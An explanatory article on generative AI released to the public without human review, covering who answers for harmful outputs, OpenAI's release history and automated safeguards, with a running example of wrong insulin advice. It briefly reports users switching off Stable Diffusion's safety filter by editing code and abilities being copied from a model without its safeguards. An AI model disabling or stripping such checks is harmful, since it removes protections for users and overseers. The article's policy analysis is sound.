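# Generative AI released to the public without human review, and who answers for harmful outputs

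## What does it mean to deploy a model without human review?

Generative AI is software that produces text, images or other material in reply to a request. Deploying a model without human review means that nobody checks its output, with the chance to change or stop it, before the user gets it. Companies now usually run the generative AI they offer directly to the public this way, most visibly in chatbots. Some outputs are wrong, and some of these errors hurt people. Who could have caught an error, and who has to answer for it, depends heavily on how the company set up the service.

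### From model to answer

The glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines a model as a computer program, often created automatically by learning from data, that processes inputs and generates outputs. This learning happens during training, when an algorithm adjusts the program's weights, the numbers that set the strength of its internal connections, to reduce its mistakes. An output is whatever the trained model produces for a particular input, such as a risk score, a label for an X-ray, or six paragraphs of advice. Running the trained model on a new input is called inference. Production inference is inference in a live service, where real people send the inputs and receive the outputs.

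People rarely use an AI model on its own. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) limits the word "model" to the trained weights and the architecture that arranges them. A system is the model together with its interface and other parts. For example, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes GPT-5 as a model and ChatGPT as a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and other components. A system may also include an output filter, a program that checks text or images and blocks what it classes as harmful. The distinction matters because one company may build a customer-service chatbot on another company's model. Sun and colleagues reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, as well as the academic literature, and found the existing definitions so blurred that it is hard to settle which company owes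 which duty.

The developer is the firm that trains the model. The operator is the firm that runs the service people use, and it may be the same firm. A professional user, such as a doctor or a lawyer, uses the output in work on someone else's behalf, whereas a member of the public uses it for private purposes. A third party is someone who is harmed by the output without having used the service, such as a man whom a chatbot falsely describes as a criminal or a child who is hurt because a parent followed a chatbot's advice.

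In human-mediated use, a professional weighs a model's output alongside other evidence. A radiologist who sees a model's estimate that a shadow is malignant also has the scan, the patient's history and years of training, and the patient hears only the radiologist's conclusion. With direct public access, no expert or reviewer assesses the output before it reaches the user. The answer then has to serve as the conclusion, and the user may have asked because they had no other way to judge.

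American medical regulation depends on much the same distinction. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some software as medical devices, and its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains which programs fall outside the legal definition of a device. A program that makes recommendations to health professionals can be excluded if, among other conditions, it lets them examine the basis for a recommendation and rely on their own judgment. Programs that make recommendations to patients or caregivers count as devices. One example is software that calculates a diabetic patient's insulin dose from food, blood sugar and expected exercise, which the FDA classes as a device because the user is not a health professional and the decision is urgent. Urgency also counts against software for professionals. A doctor in a hurry is unlikely to have time to check the reasoning,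 and time pressure worsens automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking. An expert's use of the software is therefore not enough to ensure that its output is reviewed.

### One wrong dose, three ways to receive it

A parent might ask a model what to do for a nine-year-old with type 1 diabetes whose blood sugar is 310 milligrams per decilitre, far too high, ninety minutes after an injection of rapid-acting insulin. The model's answer might be to give a correction dose now, with no warning about insulin already in the body. Rapid-acting insulin works for several hours, so the new dose would add to the first and could drive the child's blood sugar dangerously low.

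Healey, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting for Insulin-on-board in Large Language Model Advice about Pediatric Hyperglycemia*, wrote 120 versions of a caregiver's question about a hypothetical child, with blood sugar readings from 250 to 400. They counted how often a model recommended an immediate dose of insulin without an adequate warning about insulin still active from an earlier dose. The rate ranged from 34% for Anthropic's Opus 5.5 to 98% for ChatGPT's consumer chat window, which they tested on only 50 of the questions. They counted missing warnings, not injuries, and real parents may word their questions differently. The failure became very rare when the prompt mentioned a recent injection or meal, which is information the parent has.

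Other dosing errors are easier to spot. *Performance comparison of large language models for medication counseling* reports that ChatGPT said patients could take ainovirine, an HIV drug, with or without food, when the official instruction is to take it on an empty stomach. Anyone with the leaflet could catch that error. The insulin error is harder to spot because the same answer might be good advice for another child.

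Suppose the parent writes to the child's clinic through its online patient portal. At Washington University in St. Louis and its partner hospital group BJC, according to WashU, software from the medical-records company Epic drafts a reply from the message and relevant parts of the patient's record. A member of the care team edits, approves or discards the draft, and the software never sends anything itself. Clinicians at Memorial Hermann (2026), a hospital system in Houston, review drafted notes that explain test results in the same way.

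In this arrangement the clinician could have stopped the error. Clinicians know about insulin stacking, and they could ask the parent when the last injection was if the record didn't show it. If the bad advice went out anyway, the family would ask the clinician to explain, and somebody should then ask the hospital how many drafts it expected that clinician to review in an hour. Clinician review helps, but it does not catch every error. Clinicians in live pilots had to edit nearly every draft before sending it, according to *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, yet in an experiment summarised by epocrates, doctors submitted 35% to 45% of faulty drafts unedited.

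Epic's software can also skip clinician review. The company's *Community Health Network Adopts Emmie, an AI Assistant in MyChart* (2026) announces an assistant that immediately answers patients' questions about their own health records, which leaves no time for a clinician to read the answers first.

Amazon (2026) offers its online pharmacy customers AI chat support at any hour, alongside licensed pharmacists by phone. If the parent put the insulin question to a pharmacy with a similar set-up whose chatbot takes dosing questions, a pharmacist who understands stacking might be available by phone but never see the exchange.

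The people who could have prevented this error did their work weeks earlier. The pharmacy's managers, who chose which questions the chatbot would take, could have sent every question about insulin to the phone line. The developer's engineers could have trained the model to ask about the last injection before answering. Both groups could have known that mistakes of this type happen, but they had no way to know about this child's case in advance.

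The family would ask the pharmacy to explain, since the pharmacy's name is on the chat window. If the pharmacy had built the chatbot on OpenAI's models, it would find it hard to refer the family to OpenAI. Under OpenAI's *Business Terms*, the business customer is "solely responsible" for evaluating whether outputs are accurate and suit its purpose, with human review "as appropriate". But the chatbot replies within seconds, too quickly for the pharmacy to evaluate each answer before the user sees it. Unless the pharmacy holds some replies for a pharmacist to check, it can only test the chatbot beforehand and read transcripts afterwards.

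Finally, the parent asks a general chatbot at home. The developer is often the operator as well, and no clinician or pharmacist takes part, so only the parent can stop the error. The parent knows when the last injection was but may not realize that the timing matters. A parent who did would probably have mentioned it, and the results of Healey and colleagues suggest that the answer would then have been safer. The developer's staff can measure how often answers of this type go wrong, but they know nothing about the child.

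After an injury, the doctors treating the child would ask the parent for an explanation, and the parent might ask the company. Under OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which cover ChatGPT, users must evaluate an output before they use it, "using human review as appropriate", and should not treat it as a substitute for professional advice. On paper, then, the parent is the human reviewer even in this arrangement.

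Many people are in the parent's position. Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, based on a June 2026 survey, reports that 34% of US adults use chatbots for at least one health purpose and 22% use them for information about treatments. KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026) gives a similar figure, 32%, for the past year. Texas 2036's *AI is reshaping how some Americans get health information* reports from the KFF poll that 58% of these users followed up with a doctor or other provider, so about four in ten did not. The reason people most often gave Pew for asking a chatbot was speed, and having a human review each answer would slow it down.

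### Four meanings of "responsible"

Who was responsible for the child's injury? The question has at least four meanings, which Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, separate with the help of a scheme from the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022) reproduces a plainer version from the Edinburgh Declaration on Responsibility for Responsible AI. Roughly, one can ask what made the harm happen, whose duty it was to do something about it, who is liable in law, and who is morally answerable. (The Declaration adds a fifth sense, how trustworthy a person or organisation is, which concerns character more than any one harm.)

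Causing a harm is the loosest of these. Porter and colleagues count something as a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of conditions that together suffice for the result. For the injured child, the set includes the insulin already at work, an answer that recommended more, and a parent who followed the answer. If any one of these were missing, the others would not have been enough, so each is a cause, including the model's output. In the clinic's case, the set also includes the clinician's decision to send the draft. Many things can meet this test, so listing the causes does not yet single anyone out.

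When people speak of someone's responsibilities, they usually mean that the person has the job of preventing a harm. Porter and colleagues divide such jobs into tasks, moral duties and legal duties, and argue that an AI system can have only tasks because it is not a legal person and cannot choose to act differently. If they are right, a clinic that replaces its clinician with a chatbot can give it the task of answering parents, but the clinic still has the duty to answer them safely.

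They also propose tests for whether someone has assigned a job sensibly, including whether the person given the job can do it with the abilities and support available. The reviewing job that falls to the parent at home does badly on this test. Parents of diabetic children often know a good deal about insulin, and many could phone a clinic, so the job is not hopeless. But a parent who asks because they do not know what dose to give is poorly placed to check the answer.

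Legal liability means exposure to a legal sanction, such as punishment or an order to pay compensation. Sources differ on whether it requires having caused the harm. Porter and colleagues treat causation as a necessary condition, while *What's my role?* (2024), which builds on their scheme, allows that someone can be vicariously responsible without any causal contribution. For example, employers can have to pay for an employee's negligence, so a hospital might owe a patient's family money for a clinician's mistake even if its managers had done everything right.

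Blame normally requires some control over what happened and some knowledge of the danger, in addition to causing the harm. The parent gave the injection and so caused the harm as directly as anyone did, yet few people would blame a parent who followed confidently worded instructions in good faith. When no person had both control and knowledge, philosophers call this a responsibility gap.

A person can also fail at the job of preventing harm even when no harm follows. If the parent happens to phone the clinic before injecting, the child is fine and there is nothing to compensate, but somebody at the pharmacy still left insulin questions to a chatbot that could not handle them.

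### Reviewing an output, an application or a model

When a company says it reviewed its product before release, it may mean any of several things, only one of which involves reading the harmful output.

Human review, in the strict sense, means that a person reads a particular output and can change or stop it before it takes effect. The clinician reviewing the draft does this. This is the only kind of review in which someone can ask about the injection given ninety minutes earlier.

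In use-case review, staff at the company that made the model look at a proposed product, such as a pharmacy chatbot, and approve or refuse it before it goes live. They do not read its individual answers. OpenAI once required this kind of approval but later dropped the requirement. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes the broader practice of gating, in which a group of people choose who gets access to a system in order to block high-risk or out-of-scope uses. A use-case reviewer could have told the pharmacy to keep its chatbot from discussing doses. A reviewer has much less to refuse when people use a general chatbot at home, because they ask about insulin in the same chat window as homework and holiday plans.

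Review of a model happens before release and consists largely of tests. Developers typically alternate between further training and testing until the results meet their specifications, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes. Such tests can produce a failure rate, as the insulin study shows. A rate of 34% is good evidence that the model needs work, but a parent cannot use it to determine whether tonight's answer is one of the bad ones. A good answer in the test also does not guarantee a good one later, because language models generate text by sampling from probabilities. The same question, word for word, can produce meaningfully different answers, as *User Beware* describes for drug doses in patients with kidney impairment.

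Reading the logs the next morning is monitoring, which comes too late for this child but may help the next one. It also requires access to the logs. The developer of a downloadable model publishes the weights, and other people run the model on their own machines. *Sociotechnical Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Information Access* (Mitra, Cramer and Gurevich, 2024) points out that search companies typically log every query and can find the gaps in their moderation afterwards, while the developer of a released model cannot. The developer's tests before release may therefore be its last review of any kind. Solaiman notes that users can also weaken or disable a downloadable model's safety controls more easily.

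## How did the public get direct access to large models?

In February 2019 OpenAI announced a language model but declined to publish it because its staff feared how people would misuse it. In November 2022 the company released a much stronger one on a free website that anyone could sign up for. Between those dates, OpenAI first checked the people who received a model, then the products that other companies built on it, and finally mostly the behaviour of accounts already in use. None of its published procedures had OpenAI's staff read each answer before the user received it. The company did give up use-case review, which had given it a chance to make other companies put a human reviewer in their products.

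### GPT-2: choosing who gets the model

OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. The full version has 1.5 billion parameters, or weights. When OpenAI published *Better language models and their implications* (2019), it released only a much smaller version and withheld the full model's weights, the training data and the training code. It feared that people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others, and mass-produce abuse and spam.

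All of these are things a person does on purpose. The list left out wrong answers that a trusting user acts on, like the bad insulin advice. That omission was reasonable in 2019, since GPT-2 sometimes wrote about fires burning under water and usually needed a few tries to produce a good passage.

OpenAI then adopted what it called staged release, in which it would publish progressively larger versions over several months so that people could study each one before the next came out. In May 2019 it released a version with 345 million parameters to the public and gave the two largest versions to partners its staff had chosen in AI and security research. OpenAI did not vet public users, relying instead on the smaller model being less capable.

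Researchers disagreed about OpenAI's decision to withhold the full GPT-2 model. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* defended it, arguing that fake media had never been so easy to make and that people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), an essay from the teaching and research group fast.ai, made the case for release. Its author thought this case had received little thoughtful attention, but did not claim to know the right answer.

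Meanwhile, according to *How to Share Dangerous AI*, OpenAI knew of five groups that had fully replicated the model, and two Brown University graduate students with no background in language modelling did so that August.

OpenAI released the full weights of GPT-2 in November 2019 and reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". In a survey by its partners at Cornell, people had rated the credibility of the full model's text at 6.91 out of 10, slightly above the 6.72 for the next size down. Other partners, at the Middlebury Institute, had shown that extremists could train the model further to produce propaganda. OpenAI also published a program that detected about 95% of the full model's text, but it considered the program too unreliable to use alone.

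The finding on misuse is somewhat uncertain because OpenAI could not see what people did with copies of GPT-2 on their own machines. The company acknowledged that it could not know of every threat, and after November it could not control who used the model.

### GPT-3: choosing which products go live

With GPT-3, the next model, OpenAI kept the weights on its own servers. Other companies used the model through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another over the internet. OpenAI (2020) gave commercial reasons for this choice and also a safety reason, which was that it could cut off customers who misused the API but could not revoke access to a model once people had downloaded it.

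At first OpenAI admitted only a limited group of companies and researchers. Any of them that wanted to release a product to users had to pass a "mandatory production review process". Reviewers considered whether OpenAI supported that kind of use, how risky and open-ended the product was, who would use it, and how the applicant planned to deal with misuse. They worried most about open-ended products, which let users generate large amounts of text from any prompt and which OpenAI called "especially susceptible to misuse". An applicant could make a product safer by restricting its topics, filtering its outputs or keeping a human in the loop.

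The review was fairly light. On OpenAI's pre-launch form, applicants listed their safeguards and linked to a video of no more than two minutes per feature, which had to include at least one irrelevant or inappropriate input. They could usually expect a reply within two business days. When a user called Cents asked on OpenAI's developer forum whether a document-formatting tool needed approval, a respondent who appears to have worked for OpenAI said it did if more than five people would receive outputs, including internal teams. A two-minute video can show that a pharmacy chatbot answers questions about doses, but is much less likely to show that it ignores insulin from an earlier injection.

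By March 2021, OpenAI was reviewing every application and requiring safeguards before launch, which could include a human in the loop (*GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps*, 2021). That person would work for the customer, so OpenAI could require human review without staffing it. OpenAI could hardly have staffed it anyway, since more than 300 applications were producing 4.5 billion words a day. At 250 words a minute, one person could read 120,000 words in eight hours, so reading everything would have taken about 37,500 people. Nearly two years later, OpenAI's entire staff was around 300, according to Kahn's *The inside story of ChatGPT* (2023).

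OpenAI was especially strict about other companies' chatbots. In *Understanding the Guidelines for Chatbots*, a thread on the developer forum, someone apparently from OpenAI listed the reasons, starting with the risk of false information about health emergencies. Because of these risks, the person explained, chatbots had to have a clear business purpose or clear value to users. One developer objected that a character in a game could hardly misinform anyone, and suspected that OpenAI was worried about bad publicity. Another had tried a general-knowledge chatbot without content filters, which gave good travel tips for Hawaii but then said that a racist word was not racist.

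A forum answer titled *Is it allowed if I use the API* ruled out open-ended conversational AI altogether. Its author thought the risk was too high that people would become attached to the chatbot, misuse it, or take it into areas such as medical or legal advice. The answer is unsigned and undated, so it is weak evidence of official policy, but OpenAI's conduct at the time was consistent with it. According to Futurism, the company cut off the game developer Jason Rohrer in September 2021 after he refused to add automated monitoring to his website, which let people customise a GPT-3 chatbot named Samantha. One man had used it to imitate his dead fiancée.

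OpenAI ended the waiting list for GPT-3 in November 2021 (OpenAI, 2021). Developers in supported countries could sign up and start experimenting immediately, although staff still reviewed their products before launch. Instead of choosing who could try the model, OpenAI offered a free content filter, published a longer list of banned content and watched for misuse. Signing up also gave developers access to the Playground, a web page where a person types a prompt and gets the model's reply. Anyone in a supported country who registered as a developer could therefore use GPT-3 directly a year before ChatGPT was released.

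OpenAI ended pre-launch review of developers' products in two steps in the autumn of 2022, according to the changelog in its *Usage policies* (2026). From 25 October, developers could launch without waiting for approval once they had filled in a new form, provided that they followed OpenAI's policies and sent it an identifier for each end user. From 9 November, they no longer had to register their products, and OpenAI relied on automated and manual monitoring to find violations. It released ChatGPT three weeks later.

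In March 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing APIs for GPT‑3.5 Turbo and Whisper* listed the removal of pre-launch review among changes made over the previous six months, "unlocked by improving our automated monitoring". But monitoring starts only once a product has users, and it checks for policy violations. A wrong dose given in reply to an honest question may not violate any content rule. OpenAI had removed a weak check on such errors and put little in its place.

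The same month, OpenAI (2023) issued terms that left human review to the customer, much as its current ones do. OpenAI's *Sharing & publication policy* had already required a human to take ultimate responsibility for any text that a user published with GPT-3's help. Its *Safety best practices* now suggests some of the safeguards that reviewers used to look for, such as requiring users to log in and limiting the length of inputs and outputs.

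OpenAI has since brought back prior approval in some cases. Under the policies in force since 20 November 2026, customers need its approval for national security and law enforcement uses, and services need it to pass on direct access to its models. A shop does not need approval to add an ordinary chatbot to its website. The policies also forbid customers to automate high-stakes actions in medicine, law and other sensitive areas without human review, or to offer tailored advice that requires a licence without involving a licensed professional.

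### DALL·E 2: widening the circle

OpenAI opened DALL·E 2, which makes pictures from written descriptions, to larger and larger groups over about five months. It started with 200 artists, researchers and other trusted users in April 2022, and in May began admitting up to 1,000 people a week from a waiting list (OpenAI, 2022).

Jang (2022) reported in *DALL·E 2 research preview update* that users had made more than 3 million images. OpenAI's system had flagged fewer than 0.05% of the images that users downloaded or shared publicly, and human reviewers confirmed about 30% of the flagged images as violations. Even if users had downloaded or shared all 3 million, the system would have flagged at most 1,500, few enough for a small team to review, and about 450 would have been violations. The figures don't include harmful images that the system failed to flag, and these users were a select group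 who had agreed not to share photorealistic pictures that included faces.

Such an agreement was harder to rely on once OpenAI's *DALL·E now available in beta* (2022) announced in July that a million people would be invited. By then, software rejected uploaded photographs of realistic faces and attempts to depict public figures. It also refused descriptions that broke the content rules and warned repeat offenders that they could lose their accounts, according to NPR (2022).

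In September 2022, anyone could sign up for DALL·E. OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022) reported that more than 1.5 million users were making over 2 million images a day, and attributed the wider access to better filters and new ways of detecting misuse. In November, developers could build DALL·E into their own products, and users were making more than 4 million images a day, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E API now available in public beta* (2022). Over the year, filters and account suspensions had replaced selecting trustworthy users. People still reviewed some images, but only after users had received them.

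### ChatGPT: from beta testers to everyone

OpenAI opened ChatGPT to the public in one step. According to Kahn, a journalist at Fortune, the company started building it in early 2022 to gather feedback from conversations, which it needed to train better language models. Beta testers did not know what to talk to it about. OpenAI then tried to build expert chatbots for professionals, but this partly failed because it lacked the right data, and it returned to the general chatbot. If the expert chatbots had worked, OpenAI's first hugely popular product might have been one whose output reached the public through professionals.

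Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told Kahn that releasing ChatGPT was almost a last resort. According to a Forbes account quoted by Willison (2025), OpenAI had shelved the chatbot that autumn but changed its mind in November, after the alternatives failed to catch on internally and while tools such as the image generator Stable Diffusion were spreading fast. A later article, excerpted in Briefly's *The World Still Hasn't Made Sense of ChatGPT*, adds that some employees thought the product was unfinished, while Sam Altman, the chief executive, hoped to beat a competitor to market. OpenAI was also raising money at the time, but it told Kahn that the timing was a coincidence.

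In its launch announcement on 30 November, OpenAI (2022) acknowledged that the model sometimes wrote "plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers". The company said the model also usually guessed what the user meant by an ambiguous request, when ideally it would ask. A model that guesses in this way can recommend insulin without asking about the last injection.

An automated filter warned about or blocked some unsafe content, but OpenAI expected it to miss some. Users could report bad answers through the chat window and enter a contest to win up to $500 in credits for useful feedback. So the only people reading the answers were the users who had asked for them. This gave OpenAI a cheap and effective way to learn about its model's mistakes, at least those that users could recognise.

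OpenAI was both the developer and the operator of ChatGPT, so nobody outside the company had to approve it. ChatGPT was an open-ended chatbot for the general public, a kind of product OpenAI had been strict about when anyone else wanted to offer one. Within 24 hours, Kahn reports, a Stanford dermatologist was asking it medical questions, one of the uses that had been feared, though she was an expert testing it and could judge the replies.

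OpenAI had not planned for the size of the audience. Willison (2023) quotes a press account in which many employees, including some in safety roles, did not realise ChatGPT had launched. Some who did know bet on how many people would use it in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000, but a million people had used it within five days. A plan for 100,000 testers might have been defensible as research, but OpenAI kept the service open when ten times as many people turned up.

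### Google, Meta and the effect of competition

Google had a comparable chatbot but kept most people from using it. It first gave thousands of employees access to its language model LaMDA 2. As of May 2022, Google planned to invite selected academics, researchers and policymakers to try it through an app called AI Test Kitchen, according to Quartz. Small groups of the public got access that August, but Engadget's *Google is taking reservations to talk to its supposedly-sentient chatbot* reports that they could only name a place and explore it in imagination, break a goal into a list of tasks, or have a conversation about dogs.

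Google had tested the model internally for a year, had staff attack it to find flaws, and added filters, according to Silicon Republic's *Google opens its AI Test Kitchen*. Much of the protection came from keeping the demonstrations narrow, because a person who can only discuss dogs with the model is unlikely to get a wrong insulin dose from it.

DeepMind, Google's sister company, also had a chatbot, Sparrow, that could look up information on the internet. It chose not to release Sparrow for safety reasons, as The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now* noted when ChatGPT launched. Meta, by contrast, put its chatbot BlenderBot 3 on a public web page in August 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and soon drew criticism for its replies. Meta's release did not force other companies to follow.

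Google opened its chatbot to the public because ChatGPT had become popular. Kahn repeats reports that Google declared an internal "code red" because people might take their questions to a chatbot instead of a search engine. Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine Bing in February 2023, and Google began giving the public access to its own, Bard, in March. Google's engineers may have improved LaMDA in those few months, but it seems unlikely that the case for its safety had changed as much as the commercial case for releasing it. Google had little to lose by keeping a chatbot in the laboratory until a rival had a successful product, after which waiting put its search business at risk.

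### What a developer loses when it publishes the weights

Releases so far differ in how much of a model outsiders can access. Solaiman's 2023 paper on release sorts them into six levels.

| Level of access | What outsiders can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing; only the developer's staff use the model | LaMDA during its first internal tests |
| Gradual or staged | Use parts or versions as the developer releases them | GPT-2 from February to November 2019 |
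| Hosted | Use the model through the developer's own website or app | ChatGPT, DALL·E 2 |
| Cloud-based or API | Send requests from their own software to the developer's servers | GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | Run and alter the weights on their own machines | GPT-2 after November 2019 |
| Fully open | Also inspect the training data, code and other components | BLOOM, from the BigScience research project |

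Solaiman presented release as a gradient, which was useful in 2023, when people tended to argue as if models were either open or closed. The gradient describes what a developer releases, but not who can realistically use it. *Beyond Release* (2025), by Solaiman and a new group of co-authors, adds practical access, meaning whether people have the computers and technical skill to run a model, and a use for it. By that measure ChatGPT, in the middle of the table, reached far more of the public than BLOOM, at the bottom, which anyone could download but few people had a machine to run.

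The move from APIs to downloadable models matters most for controlling harm. Once a model is downloaded, the developer loses its filters and logs, and can no longer ban a user the way OpenAI banned Rohrer, because there is no account to close.

A developer cannot recall a model once people have downloaded its weights. Suppose a developer discovers that its model gives dangerous advice about insulin. If the model runs only on the developer's own servers, it can change the answers for everyone that evening. If people have downloaded the weights, it can publish a corrected version and ask them to switch, but the old copies will keep working. A company that runs a downloadable model as a public service can still filter outputs, log use and ban users. These controls depend on whoever operates the model, which may be a person at home.

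In August 2022 the company Stability AI gave researchers the weights of its image generator, Stable Diffusion, ahead of a public launch, and copies soon leaked onto the message board 4chan. Stability AI published the weights itself on 22 August, so the leak ended its control over them only days earlier than planned. The software came with a filter for explicit images, which users could switch off by editing the code.

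In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its language model LLaMA to researchers who applied, and within about a week someone had put them online for anyone to download, without Meta's permission. Limiting access to chosen recipients, as OpenAI did with GPT-2 in 2019, works only if every recipient keeps the files private. That July Meta made the next version, Llama 2, freely downloadable under a licence.

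Downloadable models no longer need a laboratory's computers. In November 2026 Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, was running Qwen 3.8 27B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on his laptop, so he could ask it questions without involving a company. The model has 27 billion parameters, eighteen times as many as the version of GPT-2 that OpenAI had hesitated to publish.

Even when a model's weights are private, another developer can copy some of its abilities by training its own model on the first one's answers. OpenAI's current policies forbid customers from doing this to build competing models, partly because, as the company points out, the abilities can carry over without the safeguards.

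### The arguments over opening access

OpenAI's main argument for opening access is that a company cannot learn how people will use a model until they use it. *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) supports this with the company's own mistakes. OpenAI had capped the length of outputs to make political disinformation harder to produce, but a pilot study then showed that the caps had little effect on violations. The company had also stopped hundreds of actors from misusing GPT-3, many in ways it had not foreseen or had not expected to be so common, such as promoting dubious medical products and role-playing racist fantasies. Academic tests often did not reflect the problems its staff saw in practice.

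This is good evidence for letting some outsiders use a model, but weaker evidence for dropping review, as OpenAI did next. The company learned this while it still reviewed products before launch and, for most of that time, had a waiting list. It also learned from DALL·E 2 when only a few thousand people had access. To justify dropping review, one would have to show that a company learns something from a million users that it doesn't learn from ten thousand, and that this knowledge is worth the additional harm. That may well be true for rare errors, which only turn up in large numbers of conversations.

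Learning from use also requires someone to notice the error. Spam and racist role-play are easy to recognise in a log, but a parent who trusts a wrong answer about insulin has no reason to report it and, if the child falls ill, may not connect the illness to the answer.

A second argument for public access is that it could prevent a few companies from controlling AI. Kahn recounts that OpenAI's founders started it in 2015 because they feared that Google, which had bought DeepMind, might monopolise advanced AI, and that they promised to make all their technology open source. By 2023 the company put the point more commercially, saying that the best way to spread the benefits of AI was "to allow everyone to build with it". But a customer of an API depends on the owner's permission, as Rohrer found out, so the argument supports downloadable models much better than it supports ChatGPT.

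Others emphasise the benefit to people who have no expert to ask. Altman wrote on Twitter in February 2023 that AI medical advisers would help those who cannot afford care. Without an unreviewed answer, these people would have to search the web or guess, and if a clinician had to approve every answer, they would lose access to the chatbot too. This is the most serious of the three arguments, and it depends almost entirely on how good the answers are.

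The critics' objections overlap with OpenAI's own earlier reasons for caution. A week after ChatGPT's launch, *The Playground is Open* (Winters, 2022), written for the privacy group EPIC, warned of significant risks of bias now that the general public could use the tools. Worries about attachment, misuse, and amateurs seeking medical or legal advice had already appeared on the developers' forum. OpenAI argued that it had become better at detecting and responding to these risks, but it never showed that they had gone away. Its argument applies better to misuse than to bad advice.

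Another objection is that one company's release can push its competitors to release too. In *Should GPT exist?*, Aaronson describes the complaints he received in early 2023, while working at OpenAI as a computer scientist. Some people were angry that the company was too secretive, but most were angry that it had been too open and had set off an arms race with Google and others. Google's change of course after ChatGPT gives the second complaint a good deal of support, because a release that looks tolerable on its own can also lead a competitor to abandon its restraint.

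Delaying a release can be useful even if, as its defenders can argue, somebody else would have released a model anyway. Stable Diffusion was already public, Meta had already tried a chatbot, and two students had reproduced GPT-2 within about six months of its announcement. Six months is still long enough to test a model on questions about insulin, and OpenAI staged its own releases on the assumption that such delays were worthwhile.

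## What checks an output when no person reads it?

When a company runs a chatbot on its own servers, it can put automated checks before, during and after each answer. Services differ, but typically the software adds the operator's instructions to the user's message and screens the message for banned content. The model may refuse to answer. If it does answer, another program screens the text as the model generates it. The service stores the exchange and monitors the account for patterns of misuse or distress. The parent's question about the child with a blood sugar of 310 goes through all these stages, and the answer can still be dangerous even if none of them malfunctions.

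### One question from start to finish

System instructions are text that the operator writes and the software places before each conversation, usually hidden from the user. The pharmacy might write that its assistant helps with orders and must send questions about doses to the phone line. The model receives the instructions, the conversation so far and the parent's new message as one long text. The operator can change the wording of the instructions but has no threshold to set. Instructions fail when they leave out a case or when the model doesn't follow them. For example, the pharmacy's instructions don't cover "Is 310 dangerous?", which isn't a question about a dose, although the answer may well contain one.

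Next, an input filter scores the message for each kind of content the company wants to catch. If a score passes the threshold, the software can block the message, show the number of a crisis line, or hand the conversation to another model. OpenAI has sent sensitive conversations to models it considers safer, according to its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The company that runs the filter chooses the categories and thresholds. Every large service has to cover child sexual abuse material, and OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* describes a new detection tool for it that the company released in November 2026.

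A filter can be too strict or too lenient. OpenAI set its early filter for GPT-3, which sorted text into safe, sensitive and unsafe, to err on the side of caution, and accepted more false alarms. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* acknowledges that ChatGPT has let through some content the company should have blocked, usually because the classifier (the program that does the scoring) underestimated its severity. The parent's message would probably pass at either setting, since it is an ordinary medical question.

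The model's training is the next safeguard. Developers train models to decline some requests and to handle others with care. For conversations about suicide or delusions, OpenAI writes detailed guides to ideal and undesired replies, then uses them to train and grade the model. Because the developer sets the standard through guides and examples, nobody can set or predict exactly what the model will refuse. It can refuse a harmless request or answer a harmful one, and OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can break down in long conversations. A refusal also would not help the parent much, who needs the model to ask about the last injection.

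An output filter can check text while the model is writing it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes one from Anthropic. It scores the user's prompt, then scores the reply in batches of tokens (the word fragments that language models produce), and blocks the rest of the reply once the score passes a threshold. By then the user may already have seen the beginning. The filter also has to judge unfinished text, and a harmless opening can lead to a harmful ending. Anthropic chose the threshold and trained this filter to detect help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so it would not block advice to inject insulin at any sensible threshold.

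After showing the answer, the service usually stores it with the question, the account and any filter scores. The operator decides what to keep and for how long, within the limits of the law and its contracts. People sometimes read these records. According to leaked documents described in Cox (2026), *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, humans read ChatGPT users' prompts to help improve OpenAI's models. But the record ends with the conversation, so someone reading it couldn't tell whether the parent gave the dose.

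Account-level monitoring combines signals from many messages and can lead to a warning, a suspension or an alert to another person. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* announces a feature that notifies someone the user has chosen when that user may need support. The operator decides how strong the signals must be before the system acts. Such systems can fail even when a user has signed up for them. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) describes a report that found such a failure. OpenAI also has staff who read flagged conversations, but Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up. A single polite question about a child's blood sugar would trigger none of these checks.

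A company could build a filter for insulin advice, but someone would have to realise in advance that insulin is a problem, and do the same for other drugs, electrical wiring, wild mushrooms and so on. A filter that sees only the conversation still couldn't tell the dangerous answers from the good ones, because the parent hasn't mentioned the last injection.

Some evidence on how much a consumer app's extra layers achieve comes from mental health, where companies have worked hard on them. In August 2026, Transluce, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, compared models in consumer chatbots with the same companies' models reached through an API. It found that the models were not generally safer in the apps, apart from banners pointing users to sources of help. A banner may matter a great deal to someone in crisis, but most of the safety in these conversations seems to come from the model's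 training.

### Why people cannot read everything

The alternative is to have people read the answers. For GPT-3's applications in March 2021, that would have taken the 37,500 readers calculated earlier, working a total of 300,000 hours a day.

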